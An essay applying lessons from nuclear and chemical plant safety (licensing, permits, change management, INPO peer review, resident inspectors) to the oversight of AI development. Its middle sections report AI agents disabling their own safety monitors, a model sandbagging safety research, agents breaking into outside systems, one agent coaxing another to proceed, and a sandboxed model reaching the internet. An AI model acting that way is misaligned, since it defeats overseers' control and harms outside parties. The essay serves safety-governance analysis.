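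A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was shut. It meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, a clue that the valve was still open, but the operators were used to high temperature readings there because of an earlier leak. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the panel did not separate the important ones from the rest.

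The operators' training then misled them. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to keep the pressure steady. Instructors had taught them never to let it fill completely, because they could lose control of the pressure. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor itself, so they took a high level in the pressuriser to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and as the reactor lost pressure, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up towards the opening. The level in the pressuriser rose while the reactor was emptying. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut their flow to a fraction. The top of the core was eventually uncovered, and about half the core melted. A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift finally had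 a backup valve closed.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that the plant's training met the NRC's standards and that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the licence examinations. The simulator they had practised on couldn't show the pressuriser filling while the pressure fell. So the crew was well qualified by the standards of the time, and it did roughly what its instructors had taught.

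The manufacturer had some warning. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote that other crews needed clearer instructions, but no such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

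### What a licence requires

American reactor operators already needed a federal licence, and after the accident the NRC made it harder to get. It raised the pass mark in the written examination from 70 to 80 percent. Candidates also take an operating test, partly in a simulator and partly by walking through the plant and explaining how they would do particular jobs. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer extra questions.

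A licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. Its holder must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to stay on active duty. Holders must also requalify by taking an operating test every year and a written examination every two years, and those who fail need more training before they go back to the controls.

In 1987 the NRC required simulators that match the plant's control room and respond as the plant would. Crews typically return to training every five or six weeks to practise accidents that most of them will never see, with gauges giving contradictory readings.

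The emergency procedures changed as well. Under the old ones, operators had to decide which accident they were having and then follow the instructions for it, which didn't help a crew that had decided wrongly. Under the new procedures, which are based on symptoms, the crew checks whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether water covers the core, and whether the heat has somewhere to go. If the pressure and temperature show that water in the reactor is close to boiling, the emergency pumps stay on, whatever the operators believe has happened, a rule that would have saved the core at Three Mile Island if the operators had followed it.

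Each shift also gained access to an adviser with engineering training, and an industry body founded after the accident began accrediting the plants' training programmes. By 1993 the NRC's training rules also covered maintenance technicians and chemists, who can disable a barrier as easily as an operator can.

### Limits, shutdown and restart

A licensed operator has to keep the reactor within its technical specifications, a legally binding list of limits. The limits cover broken equipment as well as temperatures and pressures. For instance, if one of two emergency diesel generators fails, the specifications commonly allow 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the crew must begin shutting down the reactor. The crew doesn't have to decide whether one generator is enough, because engineers settled that question earlier, when no electricity sales depended on the answer.

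Reactor operators have the authority and the duty to shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe, without asking a manager. Restarting is deliberately harder. After an unplanned shutdown, staff must work out what happened before managers approve a restart. If the reactor has exceeded one of its safety limits, which protect the fuel and the cooling system, federal rules forbid a restart until the NRC authorises it.

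The asymmetry exists because an unnecessary shutdown might cost the owner about a million dollars a day in lost electricity, while a wrong decision to carry on could destroy the whole plant. This arrangement works only if operators believe nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

### Permits to work

Maintenance creates a different problem, because the people who open up a pump are usually not the people who might start it. A permit to work keeps both groups informed by describing the job, the equipment, the precautions and how long the permit is valid. Somebody in charge of the plant isolates the equipment, often with padlocks, and signs the permit. The operators may use the equipment again only after the crew has finished the work and signed the permit back.

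Piper Alpha had a permit system. On the day of the disaster, one pump had two permits, one for an overhaul that had not started and one for work on its relief valve, which a crew had removed, leaving a metal plate over the opening. When the platform's other pump failed that night, the operators knew about the overhaul and thought they could safely cancel it, but they apparently didn't know the valve was missing. According to the public inquiry's most likely account, they started the pump and gas escaped around the plate. The platform's staff had become used to shortcuts in the paperwork, and nothing linked the two permits.

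AI developers could require a permit for any job that needs a safeguard switched off, such as repairing the software that monitors agents. The permit would state which monitor is off, which agents must stop in the meantime, and when the monitor comes back on. Unlike a padlock and a paper permit, software can stop those agents and turn the monitor back on automatically.

### The bypass at Flixborough

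The Flixborough plant made an ingredient of nylon. It passed hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through six reactors in a row. In March 1974 staff found a crack about two metres long in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue.

Each reactor stood a little lower than the last, so the pipe needed two bends. The openings on the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the pipe was 20 inches because the site had nothing larger. A flexible metal bellows connected it at each end, and scaffolding held it up. The engineers checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind could take the pressure. They didn't calculate how the pressure would push a bent pipe sideways against the bellows. Their only drawing was full-size, in chalk on the workshop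 floor.

The works engineer had left early that year, and the company had not yet replaced him. Nobody on the site was a professionally qualified mechanical engineer, so the people who designed the bypass didn't recognise that the problem was beyond their expertise. The official inquiry also criticised the company for restarting the plant without finding out why the fifth reactor had cracked or inspecting the others closely for the same fault.

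The bypass lasted two months before it gave way on Saturday 1 June, releasing a cloud of cyclohexane that exploded. Of the 28 people who died, 18 were in the control room. More people would probably have died on a weekday, when the offices would have been full.

The inquiry concluded that a modification needs the same standard of design and testing as the original plant. Engineers call the review that grew out of this management of change. OSHA's version requires a company to establish, before the change:

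- the technical reason for it
- its effect on safety and health
- what it does to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

The company must also tell the affected workers about the change and train them in it before the equipment restarts. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve to the same specification, because reviewing every such replacement would create too much paperwork.

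The Flixborough plant had installed the pipe and lost its engineer, and losing the engineer made the pipe much more dangerous. A review that looks only at equipment would miss the staffing change. Reviews also fail when work goes ahead before they are finished. BP was using the trailers at Texas City before it had finished reviewing where to put them.

### Which changes need permission

The NRC could not possibly approve every alteration at every reactor. Its rule on changes, section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, lets the owner go ahead alone unless the change affects the technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. In simplified form, the owner needs prior approval if the change would:

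- make an accident or an equipment failure more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse
- make possible a new type of accident, or a failure with a new kind of result
- push a barrier around the radioactive material past its design limit
- replace a method of calculation on which the original safety analysis relied

The owner keeps a record of these evaluations and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, so inspectors can check whether it classified its changes honestly.

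The San Onofre nuclear plant in California shows how control of changes can fail. Its owner replaced the steam generators with a redesigned model and decided that most of the redesign didn't need prior approval. In January 2012, after less than a year of use, a tube in one of the new generators leaked because the tubes were vibrating against one another. The plant never restarted. Critics argued that a full licence review might have caught the fault. It might not have, but the owner wanted the change and also decided how much scrutiny it needed.

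Every criterion in the rule compares the altered plant with a written safety analysis of the existing one. AI developers have no analysis as complete, and nobody can calculate whether a new round of training makes an accident "more than minimally" more likely. But two of the criteria carry over fairly well. A developer can ask whether a change lets the model reach something it couldn't reach before, and whether it weakens a barrier on which the safety case relies. Either kind of change could require approval from someone outside the project.

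### Who operates an AI model?

At a reactor, the operator is the licensed person at the controls. In AI development, the staff who launch training runs, the staff who supervise agents, and the users of a released model each do part of that job.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that many critical systems have trained operators and were never meant for the untrained public. They add that industry guidance on human error mostly assumes a trained operator. A chatbot has hundreds of millions of users who have had no training and who will use it in ways its developer never considered.

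Those users sometimes hold the restart authority too. The monitor OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session, and the user then decides whether the model may continue. This is sensible when an agent is reorganising a spreadsheet, but the user wants the task finished and may not understand what the agent was doing when it stopped. Reactor rules avoid leaving the restart decision to someone in that position.

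No published scheme appears to license people for any of these roles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its account of how it meets American and European AI laws, says that employees and contractors undergo screening and regular training. It lists this among protections against insiders who might steal or misuse models, and describes no examination for people who launch or supervise runs. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems, for example to select job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, it sets no test of competence and isn't aimed at a developer's own training runs. Professional bodies sell certificates in AI governance, but these mainly test knowledge of laws and policies.

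Licensing everyone who uses a chatbot makes no sense, so the developer has to make the product safe for untrained users, as the maker of a microwave oven does. Inside a company, the people who can launch a large run or respond to a serious alert are few enough to test individually. They could practise on replays of real incidents, reading an agent's log as it grows and deciding when to stop the agent. The 2026 break-ins produced a lot of material for these exercises.

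The objection to licensing AI operators this way is that a reactor barely changes during the six years of a licence, while a new model may appear within weeks. Training on one model's behaviour could mislead an operator about the next, as simulator training misled the crew at Three Mile Island. This is a good reason to borrow from symptom-based procedures. An operator can follow a rule to stop any agent that reaches an address outside its list without knowing why that model did so.

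### When the operator is a model

Developers increasingly leave supervision to AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. People get involved when the system raises an alert. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, and no human team could read as much material as the system does.

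Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes the trouble with relying on people to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator's remaining duties are to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong. In 1987, for example, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice, so the better the automation, the less prepared the operator is for a failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

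She also pointed out that if a computer is given a job because it makes better decisions than a person, the person supervising it can't easily tell whether those decisions are right. This is even more true of AI. An engineer who supervises ten coding agents may not be able to follow what one of them is doing, and after a year of approving their work may be worse at writing code without them.

An AI model acting as an operator creates problems that Bainbridge's computers didn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding work in October, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers framed a task as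 safety research and about 16 percent when they framed it as capabilities research.

In a plant, the October cases would be unreviewed changes to a barrier, and the November result resembles a technician who does proof tests carelessly and signs them off. Managers can interview, retrain or dismiss a careless technician. With a model, the developer can at least make sure that no agent has permission to change its own monitor, and can have a different model or a person check a sample of the model's safety work.

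The authority to approve work also needs protecting. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent hesitated because it recognised that the attack wasn't part of its task. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A permit to work is useless if anybody can sign it, so agents need a way to verify that an approval came from a person entitled to give it. Until they have one, a reasonable rule would be that any agent can stop work but none can authorise it.

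An operator's examination is harder to design for a model than for a person, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The developer would also have to repeat the examination after every update to the model.

### Small changes to live systems

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the required review. The change was a few lines of text and involved no new training, but it affected Grok's answers to people around the world. xAI promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

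Bloomfield and Rushby mention a more damaging example from ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but this update was a file of information about new threats that went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike had in effect classed it as a replacement in kind. AI developers face the same temptation with new instructions, tools and filters, because none of these changes the model's weights.

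The "Framework change management" chapter of OpenAI's governance framework covers changes to the framework itself. It lists who may propose them, and requires the company to show important ones to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish the reasons within 30 days. For models, the framework says OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an update or has reason to think the risk has changed materially. This gives some control over model changes, but "may" lets the company decide which ones to check.

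A model's situation can also change while it works. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that whenever a long-running task gives a model new capabilities, somebody should reassess which tools it may use and whether it should continue. Doing this by hand for thousands of agents isn't practical, but a guard could do a crude version by pausing any agent that acquires a password or connection it didn't have at the start.

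### Stopping and restarting in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its development twice within three months. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need that month to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed.

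OpenAI also wrote a rule similar to a reactor operator's duty to shut down. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which is the right default when an engineer is uncertain. In late August the company promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart.

The arrangements failed their first well-documented test, which *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes based on OpenAI's incident report. On 20 September, a research model in a sandbox was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found that it could still use the service that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped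 automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

The harm was trivial, since the chatbot's answers were mostly useless. But the detector, the engineer and the off switch form one barrier, and two of the three didn't work properly that day. A drill would probably have exposed both faults.

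OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. It dropped the model involved and planned a new run. Before resuming, it moved its training environments offline and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, and OpenAI announced it on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

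OpenAI handled this restart better than Flixborough's operators handled theirs, because it found the cause, looked for related faults and tested the repairs under attack. It gave the public less detail about the failed shutdown. Zinner points out that OpenAI described the network repairs in detail in its incident report but said little about stopping a run, except that it was addressing the gaps.

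OpenAI did not need any outsider's agreement to restart, and it has not said publicly who approved the decision. It does have a body somewhat removed from the research teams, its board's safety committee, which it had assigned to oversee its review of the July break-in, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this as of 22 October.

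No accident prompted Anthropic to delay parts of its AI development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful.

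| Pause or wait | Reason | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: two weeks without reinforcement learning on its newest models | The Hugging Face break-in and early results from Astra | Stronger isolation and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September: no training, evaluation or tool use by its most capable models | A model reached the internet from a sandbox | Repairs and attempted break-outs | OpenAI |
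| Anthropic, until January: no main training run for its next model | Security and alignment work, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks, and the work | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, each new frontier model: no use in capabilities research | An experiment in slowing down | 14 days | Anthropic |

The 14-day wait is a hold point before a model starts to influence its successors, a stage that most AI policies neglect. A reactor's hold points end when the results match the predictions, whereas this one ends after a fixed time. Two weeks is enough to run many tests and to watch the model in low-risk jobs. The control would be stronger if Anthropic wrote down beforehand which findings would extend the wait and named someone outside the research team who could extend it.

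## Learning from incidents, peer review and resident inspection

Most of the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 followed incidents of their own. A company that learns only this way has to suffer each kind of failure at least once. Chemical and nuclear companies also try to learn from near misses, including those at other companies' plants. When this works, it follows a loop:

1. Something goes wrong at a plant, whether or not it does any harm.
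2. The staff report it.
3. Somebody works out why it happened and where else it could happen.
4. The other plants get a warning that tells them what to change.
5. Somebody checks that they have changed it.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

An incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant on 24 September 1977 was analysed, but the analysis did not lead to a warning. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014) is an account by the shift supervisor on duty that day. The incident began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did eighteen months later, and its lesson was that crews should leave the emergency pumps running even if the pressuriser seems full.

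Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, investigated. Bert Dunn, the engineer who asked for clearer instructions, warned in February 1978 that cutting the emergency water so early could have damaged the core if the reactor had been at full power. Another department worried that new instructions might cause a different problem and referred the question to a manager, who left it unresolved for months. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers.

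The Kemeny Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, found that both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clearer instructions. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been pressing his superiors about the Davis-Besse plant, finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, said in Time magazine that its members were most troubled that people had ignored signs that such an accident was possible.

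Several people had understood the danger, but none of them had the job of getting the lesson to every control room that needed it. A similar failure occurred within a single company in 2026, when one team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages but the company's leaders failed to grasp their significance.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, Kemeny's panel recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. The electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every American company with a working nuclear plant belongs.

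INPO's main tool is the peer evaluation. Every two years or so, a team that includes staff from other plants spends about two weeks on a site, watching crews run the reactor, repair equipment and practise in the simulator. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO vice president explains that if the team finds a serious gap, it writes up the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement", and INPO works with the plant to make sure the right repairs happen. INPO also collects event reports from all its members and sends out warnings with recommendations, steps that were missing in 1977. It has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan from the industry.

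Each evaluation ends in a grade, from 1 for the best plants to 5 for the worst. INPO's president has traditionally presented the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a poor grade has to face peers who know about it. These peers run reactors too, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile. A poor grade can also cost money. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

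Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO's first decade or so *Hostages of Each Other*. The public does not distinguish much between different companies' reactors, so a bad accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to care how well the others run their plants and to tolerate their criticism.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. In an essay on insurance and AI, aashishreddy argues that INPO emerged partly because companies realised they could have to pay for somebody else's negligence.

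Rees also found that peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was still inadequate, and the two top executives soon left. The owner could tolerate INPO's criticism until a regulator used its power to close the plant.

### How much difference INPO made

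American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. They now average well below one. These shutdowns are a fair measure of how well a plant runs, because each one begins with something going wrong and strains the safety equipment. Camacho reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output.

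The improvement is real, but INPO's contribution is uncertain. The NRC tightened its rules on training, simulators and procedures in the same years, and plant owners had strong commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns. Jeff Place, the INPO vice president, estimates that recovering from even a very simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so going from seven a year to one would save an owner about $60 million a year per reactor. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

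No published study appears to separate INPO's effect from those of regulation and the market, though economists have measured some of the market's effect. In 2012, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared reactors that passed to new owners in deregulated electricity markets with those that did not, and found that deregulation and consolidation had raised output by about 10 percent. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that the sales had not made reactors less safe and might have made them slightly safer. All these reactors were INPO members throughout, so something besides INPO clearly affected their performance too.

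Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, gives INPO much of the credit and told Camacho that its process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh is well placed to judge, but his praise also supports the NRC's plans to inspect plants less often, which he has defended by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

That policy looks riskier given which companies are entering the industry. Nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme for new reactors when Camacho wrote in April 2026, and only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics thought it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says newcomers haven't seen the gains in reliability and tend to regard INPO as more red tape. They also have designs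 to protect from rivals, so INPO has been signing confidentiality agreements with some of them to allow them to talk.

Many of these start-ups come from Silicon Valley. They compete with one another, guard their technology and have never run a reactor, so they are a better guide than the electricity companies of 1979 to how AI companies might react to an organization like INPO. Most of the electricity companies had a local monopoly and could share safety lessons with companies in other states without losing customers.

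### Resident inspectors

The NRC also keeps its own inspectors, usually two or more, at every operating plant. They live nearby, have offices on the site and can go almost anywhere without an escort or an appointment. On a typical day they visit the control room, read the logs, sit in on the morning meeting and watch a test or a repair. They report to the NRC's regional office. The NRC moves them to another site after several years and restricts their financial interests, so they don't come to identify with the people they inspect.

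A resident inspector can see whether daily practice matches the written procedures, which a visitor who announces the visit weeks ahead often can't. But two inspectors can check only a small sample of the work that hundreds of people do, and they see little of the design work that engineers do elsewhere or of decisions at head office. Place gives corporate performance as an example of an area where INPO works and the NRC typically doesn't.

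Inspectors can also see a problem without recognising it. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held the pressure. Inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid but had not realised what they meant. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, blames the owner for putting production ahead of safety and cites a report by Congress's auditors on the NRC's failure. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. INPO's visiting teams had also missed the problem.

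The plant had an active regulator, on-site inspectors and demanding peers, and it still came close to a serious accident. The process for learning from incidents did work afterwards. The NRC required other plants with the same type of reactor to inspect their vessel lids, and many owners replaced theirs.

### Reporting AI incidents

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI has to INPO. Four companies founded it in 2023, and every major frontier developer except xAI belongs (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It has no known equivalent of INPO's site visits or grades, and it can't make anyone join or act on a warning. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry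 groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power.

Some reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
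- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- one of the catastrophic risks covered by the law comes about and does harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The first three categories in California's definition require actual harm, so most near misses don't qualify. If the NRC had used this definition in 1977, Davis-Besse would have had nothing to report. American chemical plants, by contrast, have to investigate incidents that could reasonably have caused a major release. In California, an agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone would count only if it had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

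The state will publish an anonymous summary of the reports once a year, starting in 2027. This protects the companies' secrets, but it is a slow way to warn a rival whose agents may already have the same fault. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later rules, and says that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In Britain, where no such duty exists, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach.

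OpenAI has gone further than the law requires. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September guidelines, lists investigating such incidents as one of three parts of a safety case for training. A safety engineer would want near misses published. But most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so competitors learned of them months later, and OpenAI itself chose which cases to publish.

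In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have been slow to notice the breach or slow to report it, but in either case the people responsible for the portal did not know for about three months that they should check it.

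Learning from another organization's incident has worked at least once in AI. OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins it had missed. But a week after the same announcement, UK AISI still had agents running with open internet access. INPO and the NRC check that nuclear plants have acted on a warning, but no one does this for AI.

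### Proposals for peers and inspectors

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argues that the nuclear industry offers AI companies a blueprint for regulating themselves. Bhardwaj also considers government rules essential, but wants companies to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj borrows Rees's idea that AI companies are hostages of one another.

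AI companies, though, are hostages to one another in two conflicting ways. A disaster at one company could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect them all, which gives them a reason to watch one another. But as Bhardwaj also points out, if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear companies felt little of that second pressure, because a utility in Ohio gained nothing by starting its reactor before one in Georgia.

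Thomas wants to remove the second pressure by law, with a plan based on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers must belong to FINRA to trade, and it can fine members or ban them for life. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would write binding rules subject to the agency's approval. For example, a model that scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to pass further tests before its developer could release it. If the developer released it anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

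One attraction of this plan is that minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them later. Thomas also expects the forum to pay market wages, which government agencies struggle to match, and to borrow company staff, who know things that no outsider does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes his offer in September to give an independent team desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The team could publish its main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including what access it "received or didn't receive". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan within hours. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,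 Amodei (2026) proposed making them compulsory as one of five principles for legislation.

Anthropic's evaluators can publish their findings, a significant power that NRC inspectors don't quite have because their findings go out through the agency. But the evaluators have no authority to stop a training run, and until a law requires their presence, Anthropic, which invited them, can presumably ask them to leave.

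The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary steps. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

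*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy document from November, proposes basing federal examiners at AI companies, modeled on the government's oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Agencies and national laboratories would first have six months to draw up a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Examiners would then have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while a model is still being built. They would review only national security matters, not business decisions or what models are allowed to say.

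The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, takes a similar approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

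| Scheme | Whom the reviewers work for | What makes a company listen |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | The nuclear industry | Other chief executives, insurers, and the NRC in the background |
| NRC resident inspectors | The government | Fines and orders to shut down |
| Thomas's supervised forum | The AI industry, under a federal agency | Fines and suspension of a model |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | An independent organisation | Published findings |
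| SAFE AI Act | The government | The Commerce Secretary's power to block a release |

An inspector at an AI company would have one advantage over an inspector at a reactor, because nearly everything that agents do leaves a written record. The inspector could search millions of transcripts with software, whereas nobody can replay last month's maintenance on a pump. The records help only if the company hands all of them over and the inspector understands them. The failure at Davis-Besse in 2002 was a failure of understanding, and the AI industry has far fewer experienced evaluators than the nuclear industry has engineers.

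### Capture and antitrust

Critics of self-regulation fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. INPO's board consists of utility chief executives. Thomas concedes that the danger is real and would be more concentrated in a forum with perhaps a dozen powerful members. In the 1990s, for example, American stock dealers kept their profits high by avoiding certain prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission responded by requiring more outsiders on the board of their self-regulator. Thomas proposes independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers, and adds that companies already influence policy through hidden lobbying.

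Government inspectors aren't immune to industry influence, as the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running shows. With private evaluators, a company that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposes requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the company and setting up a system to rate and assign them. Large developers could also use costly rules to keep out small rivals. Thomas thinks this matters less in AI than in finance, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture.

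Antitrust law is another difficulty because it restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that warn one another about a flaw in a sandbox are unlikely to harm any customer, but a court might treat an agreement not to release models before a certain date as a cartel. An INPO for AI could probably start with warnings and site visits under existing law. Joint limits on speed would be much safer legally with the kind of permission from Congress that Thomas proposes.

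### Lawsuits and candour

An honest incident report can be used against a company in court. The company's lawyers may therefore want staff to write down as little as possible, which would leave few reports to learn from.

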